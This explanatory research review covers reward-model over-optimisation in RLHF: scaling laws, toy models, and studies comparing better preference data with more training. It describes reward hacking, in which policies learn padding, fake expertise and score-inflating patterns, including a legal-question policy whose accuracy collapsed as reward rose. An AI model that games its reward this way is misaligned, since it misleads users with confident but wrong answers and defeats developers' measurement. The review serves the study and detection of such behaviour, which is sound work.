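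GPT-5.5 graded the answers to open-ended medical questions. The 4-billion-parameter policy scored 13.0 on the accuracy criteria of HealthBench-Hard, compared with 10.6 with ordinary GRPO and 13.3 with the best variant. Freezing the checklist's wording and weights while keeping the rest of the method lowered the score by 3.2 points. Removing the coverage and support checks lowered it by 1.2 points.

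The final version of the checklist was of little use by itself. A new policy trained on it scored 9.0, barely above the untrained model's 8.8 and below the 10.6 from ordinary GRPO. Fan and Yoon suggest that the sequence of revisions matters because each revision addresses errors the policy is making at the time. A criterion revised to catch a mistake that appears late in training may do little for a new policy early on.

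## More optimisation or better preference data

A developer whose policy still produces padded or falsely expert answers can keep training it against the existing reward model or collect better comparisons. Further training helps if the reward model ranks answers correctly and the policy still has room to improve against it. If the reward model ranks a bad kind of answer above a good one, further training produces more of the bad kind.

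### The same optimiser with two sets of weights

In the toy model, substance had a weight of 0.49 and expert tone a weight of 0.90 when only 40% of labellers recognised the falsely expert answer. Suppose a policy gives the plain, correct road-salt answer 90% of the time and the falsely expert one 10% of the time, and now trains on this reward. Optimisation multiplies each answer's starting probability by

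exp(strength × reward)

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This is the exact solution of the usual training objective. The strength is 1/β, so a KL penalty of 0.1 per nat corresponds to a strength of 10.

| Strength | Fake-expert share, weights 0.49 and 0.90 | Fake-expert share, repaired weights 1.39 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 14% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 46% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 87% | almost none |

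With the faulty weights, the fake answer scores 0.41 higher than the correct one, so each unit of optimisation strength multiplies its odds by about 1.5. With the repaired weights, it scores 1.39 lower, so each unit divides its odds by four. Optimising with the repaired reward brings the fake answer's share below 3% and moves the policy only 0.04 nats from its start. With the faulty reward, the share reaches 87% and the policy moves 1.6 nats.

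The outcome also depends on which answers the policy can write. Suppose one answer in a hundred is both expert and correct, in place of a plain one. Under the faulty weights, that answer scores 1.39, more than the fake. The share of fakes then rises to 30% at strength 5 but falls to 7% at strength 10, because stronger optimisation shifts the policy towards the expert, correct answers.

When the policy can't answer a question, it may be able to produce only filler or fake expertise, and then even a mild labelling error does damage. When 60% of labellers chose correctly, tone kept a weight of 0.49, which at optimisation strength 10 raises the share of fakes from 10% to 94%. The repaired weights score both bad answers 0, so they leave the share at 10% but don't teach the policy to admit ignorance.

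### Over-optimisation curves

The standard measurements of this effect come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed too many measurements to afford human labels, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a policy against each small model, using either PPO or best-of-n, which samples n answers to a prompt and keeps the one the small model scores highest. They used the gold model to measure the true quality of the results.

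Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in true quality closely followed

best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

PPO: d · (a − b · log d)

where a describes how fast quality rises at first and b how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = a/(2b), with a gain of a²/(4b). If a is 1 and b is 0.2, to take invented values, the peak comes at 6.25 nats, which is the best of about 1,400 answers. At 25 nats the whole gain has gone. Halving b would double the best possible gain and let the developer optimise to four times the KL divergence before stopping.

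Larger reward models had smaller values of b. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons gave a substantial improvement, but going over the same comparisons four times made no difference. The threshold applies to reward models trained from the start on ordinary pairs. It is consistent with the repairs that worked with 1,000 targeted pairs, because those pairs were added to a much larger set of preference data.

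Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty worked like early stopping. It didn't improve answers at a given KL distance from the initial model, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. PPO also needed far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a number of nats that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

Their formula gives a rough estimate of the benefit of repeated retraining. If a developer splits the same total distance into k rounds and retrains the reward model for each, the predicted gain rises by b · d · log k. Three rounds add 1.10 · b · d, and a fourth adds only 0.29 · b · d more. The later simulations by Wolf and colleagues, in which progress levelled off after three rounds, fit this pattern.

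Training without a separate reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a 2024 study of DPO and related methods, found that the PPO formula fitted win rates judged by GPT-4 well. Adding a length correction to the objective didn't remove over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models held to a smaller KL budget, relied more on simple features such as length.

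A flawed reward doesn't always make quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a reward that is too high by the same constant for every answer. It still ranks answers perfectly, so picking the best of more answers can't do systematic harm. The harm depends on whether the errors favour the behaviour that optimisation selects. Quality can also fall from the start, or fall and then recover, as it did in the toy example once the policy could write an expert, correct answer.

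The 2022 experiment leaves out the most important error for fake expertise, which is the labeller misjudging the answer. The gold model's labels were correct by definition, so the curves show only how far the reward model's scores depart from the gold model's. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. They also mention that in other experiments, optimised policies wrote very long answers when a short one would have been better.

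### How much quality the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no tidy formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. In their model, the average gain in true quality over the starting policy is at most

σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality among answers, K is the KL budget in nats, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that any given answer suits a given prompt. p measures overlap, or how much the comparisons collected for some prompts help with others. The smaller of the two quantities inside the minimum sets the limit.

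The proof bounds the gain twice. For the KL budget, it starts from a policy that chooses without regard to quality, whose average gain is zero. A general inequality about KL divergence limits how far any other policy within the budget can raise that average. If quality follows a normal distribution, then for every positive number t

gain ≤ K/t + t · σ²/2

and the best choice of t makes the right-hand side σ√(2K).

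For the data, M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt at hand. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those brings no gain on average. At best, a policy can pick the best of the 2pM suitable answers that were compared, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a reward model that come within a constant factor of the combined bound, which shows that the bound is tight up to that factor.

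Because of the logarithm, extra data of the same kind raises the data limit only slightly. With an illustrative p of 0.001, 300,000 comparisons give a limit of 3.58σ, which applies once the KL budget exceeds 6.4 nats. Doubling the comparisons raises this limit to 3.77σ, about 5% more, and using 3 million raises it by 17%. For a policy that has moved only 3 nats, extra comparisons wouldn't raise its limit, but doubling the KL budget to 6 nats would raise it by 41%.

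To test the formula, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as a simulated labeller. It compared 300 pairs of answers for each of 1,000 prompts from Arena. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then used 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers each, to measure the highest true quality each reward model could achieve at any strength of optimisation.

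For the smallest reward model, a curve proportional to √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, which is not significantly worse, but √(log M) did significantly better for the two larger reward models. Both logarithmic curves imply steeply diminishing returns, so the practical lesson is the same whichever is right.

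The researchers repeated the test for the two smaller sizes with noisy labels, 33.6% of which were wrong. The √(log M) curve still explained about 95% to 96% of the variation. This noise was harmless because the simulated labeller chose at random, with probabilities that depended on the quality gap, so it mostly erred on close pairs and never favoured a particular style.

The experiment was limited to optimising by best-of-n and by reweighting stored answers with the exponential rule from the toy example. The researchers did not train a policy with PPO or use human labels. They also increased M by adding prompts, so their smallest dataset covered two prompts and their largest covered a thousand. The curve may therefore reflect the variety of prompts as much as the number of comparisons.

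More importantly, the theory assumes that the developer chooses pairs without knowing which answers are good. Targeted pairs break this assumption because they are picked to expose a known fault. In the bold-text and list experiments, about a hundred such pairs were enough to create a clear preference, and no smooth curve in M would predict that. The formula also doesn't cover systematic error. If labellers prefer fake expertise, a larger M brings the reward model closer to their preference, and "true quality" in the formula means quality as they see it.

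### Full training runs with PPO

In 2024, Ivison and colleagues tested the trade-off in training runs, changing the preference data, the algorithm and the reward model one at a time. The table compares DPO and PPO on five datasets. Before preference training, the policy scored 56.8 on average and 56.6 on truthfulness.

| Preference data | Average, DPO | Average, PPO | Truthfulness, DPO | Truthfulness, PPO |
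|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 58.5 | 55.8 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 56.2 | 54.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 60.0 | 58.0 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 68.1 | 60.1 |
| UltraFeedback, separate ratings | 61.0 | 62.2 | 69.3 | 71.5 |

PPO beat DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. The gap between the best and worst datasets was 6.3 points with either algorithm. Even without the Chatbot Arena data, whose low average comes mostly from poor safety scores, the gap was 4 to 5 points. The choice of data therefore affected scores several times as much as the choice of algorithm.

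The truthfulness columns are more relevant to fake expertise. Switching from DPO to PPO lowered truthfulness on four of the five datasets and raised it only on the best one, UltraFeedback. This fits the toy model, in which the same optimiser helps or harms depending on the weights. The evidence is only suggestive, because DPO and PPO differ in more than how hard they optimise.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review, sums up these results as an 8% improvement from better data against 2.5% from PPO. Those figures aren't comparable, because the 8% is the gain over a policy with no preference training on the two abilities that improved most, while the 2.5% is PPO's largest lead over DPO, in mathematics. The review also recommends PPO when preference data are limited or biased. PPO can help with limited data, since the policy explores answers that the dataset lacks, but it can't correct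 biased labels, because its reward model learns from them.

A better reward model helped less than expected. Ivison and colleagues trained four reward models that varied in size and training data, which was either UltraFeedback alone or a larger mixture of datasets. The best-of-16 column gives the average score when the reward model picks the best of 16 answers from the starting policy.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Best of 16 | School mathematics after PPO | Average after PPO |
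|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

Adding the mixture raised the smaller reward model's benchmark score by almost 19 points, yet the policy trained with that reward model did slightly worse. Making the reward model five times larger raised the policy's average by 0.6 points, mostly from gains in mathematics. These averages can't show whether the answers became less padded, because most of the benchmarks measure abilities such as arithmetic and coding.

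In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found much the same with a harder benchmark. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with results from picking the best of 16 answers. The score was far less informative in 17 PPO runs, where poor reward models gave poor policies but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 gave policies of about equal quality. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint of each run, which would hide any difference in how soon over-optimisation set in.

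They also found that policies did much worse when the reward model came from a different line of models than the policy, or had learned from different prompts than those used in PPO. This probably explains why some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped. A mismatch in prompts might also explain part of the earlier result, since Ivison and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback's prompts and the UltraFeedback reward models did best. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports that reward models of similar accuracy can produce policies of different quality, and that accuracy predicts the outcome of best-of-n better than that of PPO.

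In a newer study, *EnGRICH* (2026), better feedback did carry over to the trained policy. Its reward model writes an assessment before giving its verdict, and learned from critiques written by people as well as from their choices. The study trained one small policy against each of several reward models for 100 steps of GRPO on HelpSteer3 prompts. The policy trained against the reward model that had learned from human critiques did best on all three benchmarks. A run of 100 steps is too short to show whether the advantage lasts under heavier optimisation.

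### More prompts, more samples, more reasoning

Another way to increase optimisation is to train the policy on more prompts. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance tried this at an unusually large scale in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They added 5 million new prompts to an original million and trained a policy of about 25 billion parameters with PPO. Its score peaked at 37.7 around step 3,500 and then declined. Training on the original prompts alone had reached the same best score.

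The policy's answers to about 90% of the new prompts received rewards above 0.5, the score for an answer as good as the reference. But when the researchers read the high-scoring answers, many were worse than the references and contained patterns that inflated the score. The problem was more frequent and severe at higher scores.

They then kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest rewards, and trained on mathematics and coding first. A policy of about 150 billion parameters improved from 34.0 to 35.4 on a harder test and from 64.4 to 67.6 in human ratings. Prompt selection alone accounted for most of the gain on the harder test. Using 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of 10% made the smaller policy worse.

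How long training stayed useful depended on the reward. Scores improved throughout on tasks where a program checked the answer. They improved until about step 2,800 where a judge compared the answer with a known correct one, and declined after about step 2,100 where the judge had only a good sample answer for comparison, as in creative writing. Filler and fake expertise are most likely in this last group, where scores peaked earliest. The study varied prompts, not preference labels, so it shows the limits of more optimisation but not what better labels would have achieved.

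Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) found in *Does RLHF Scale?* that sampling more answers to each prompt helped at first but soon made little difference. Larger reward models brought modest gains, and larger policies benefited less than smaller ones from a fixed reward model. More plentiful and varied training data improved the reward model.

Another option is to let the judge reason before it gives a verdict, which takes more computation. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared such judges with ones that give only a verdict. In seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge reached a higher peak, as measured by an independent "gold" judge. Between their peak and the end of training, policies trained with verdict-only judges lost 60 Elo points on average, while those trained with reasoning judges lost 130. By the usual Elo conversion, a policy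 at its peak would beat its final version about 59% of the time with a verdict-only judge and 68% with a reasoning judge.

The researchers trained the verdict-only judges by imitation and the reasoning judges with GRPO. The training method may therefore explain the difference, so this result doesn't prove that reasoning is harmful. Enlarging the verdict-only judge improved policies more reliably than enlarging the reasoning judge.

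### What labels and computation cost

Prices for labels are easier to find than prices for training. Another 300,000 comparisons would cost $30,000 to $210,000 at the 10 to 70 cents per label estimated for Skywork's curated data, and would raise the limit on quality by 5% in the example with p = 0.001. Specialists cost much more per label, but the repairs that used targeted pairs needed far fewer labels.

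The sources mostly report computation as ratios or hours. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* puts the training cost of PPO at four to eight times that of simpler methods such as DPO. Adversarial training with Adv-RM took three times as long as ordinary training. A small run can be very cheap. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with GRPO in about 4.2 hours on one H200 chip. If that chip rents for $4 an hour, the run cost about $17, as much as 24 to 170 Skywork labels. However, their reward was a simple formula, and a large policy with a large reward model would cost far more.

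The reward model also uses part of the available computation. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) divide the computation in a GRPO run into writing answers, updating the policy and scoring the answers. They held the total roughly fixed and varied the division, using policies of up to 7 billion parameters on mathematics. With simple rules as the reward, a 3-billion-parameter policy earned the most reward when updates took about 72% of the computation. With a separate 7-billion-parameter model scoring each step of the working, the best share for updates was about 44%, partly because the scoring took a lot of computation.

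The best division of the budget also depended on how success was measured. The division with the highest accuracy often used more updating than the one whose working a judge rated highest. On 500 test questions, the best accuracy ranged from 69.8% to 71.4% across the five rewards, a difference that chance could explain. Wilhelm and Kao conclude that a developer has to specify the target before dividing the budget. Their budget leaves out the price of labels, so their results can't show whether developers should move money from computation to data.

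### Finding out which limit applies

A developer can find out which is needed by saving the policy at regular intervals and plotting each checkpoint's KL divergence from the starting policy, its average reward, and its quality on a measure not used in training. For filler and fake expertise, that measure should include the share of answers with each fault, as judged by people who can recognise it.

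| As KL grows | Likely limit | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and quality both rise | Optimisation | Train further |
| Reward rises, quality stalls or falls | The reward | Go back to the best checkpoint and improve the preference data |
| Neither rises | The policy, its prompts or the training settings | Change those before buying labels |
| Quality rises on average, but fakes become more common | A blind spot | Add targeted pairs with labels from specialists |

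The medical runs with checklist rewards by Yang and colleagues show the change from the first row to the second. Without hidden criteria, more optimisation raised both the training reward and the independent score until about step 240, when the independent score peaked. Over the next 360 steps, the training reward climbed to 72% while the independent score fell.

One benchmark isn't enough to decide whether a policy needs more optimisation. When Ivison and colleagues trained their policies for longer, scores on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers, kept improving, but scores on school mathematics and on instructions that a program can check declined. A developer watching only AlpacaEval would have concluded that the policy needed more training.

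Sahoo and Shenk's experiment shows how a badly chosen average can hide a collapse in accuracy. They rewarded a policy only for citations, legal jargon and length, as in the toy model with no weight on substance. The policy was supposed to answer yes-or-no legal questions within 256 tokens and end with its answer. The reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mainly because only 10.9% of the final responses still contained a properly formatted answer. The policy wrote so much that the token limit often cut off the end.

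During training, Sahoo and Shenk tracked quality by scoring right answers +1, wrong answers −1 and missing answers 0. On the test questions, the average score would have dropped only from 0.10 to 0.03, because missing answers replaced wrong ones as well as right ones. Their running correlation between reward and quality was more useful. It stayed near zero throughout, so the reward had never measured correctness. They also propose a "regret gap", which puts reward and quality on one scale and subtracts the growth in quality from the growth in reward. They set that scale during the first tenth of training, assuming that reward and quality rise together then, but there is little reason to expect this with such a poor reward.

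If the reward model is the limiting factor, the developer has to choose between collecting more comparisons and collecting different ones. To decide, the developer can train reward models on a quarter, half and all of the existing pairs, and optimise a policy against each. If peak quality keeps rising with the amount of data, collecting more of the same may be worthwhile. If the share of fakes at that peak doesn't fall, the extra pairs probably lack the right comparison or repeat the same labelling error. Before blaming the data, the developer should check that the reward model and the policy come from the same line of models and use similar prompts, since Malik and colleagues found that a mismatch in either can ruin a run by itself.

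A rise in fakes takes more checking to detect early, while it is still small. Specialists would have to examine about 1,000 answers from each of the two checkpoints to have an 80% chance of noticing a rise from 10% to 14%, as at strength 1 in the toy example. For a rise to 46%, about 20 from each would be enough. In the next round of training, the developer can use the fakes they find as rejected answers, paired with correct answers to the same questions, as long as the next test uses new questions.
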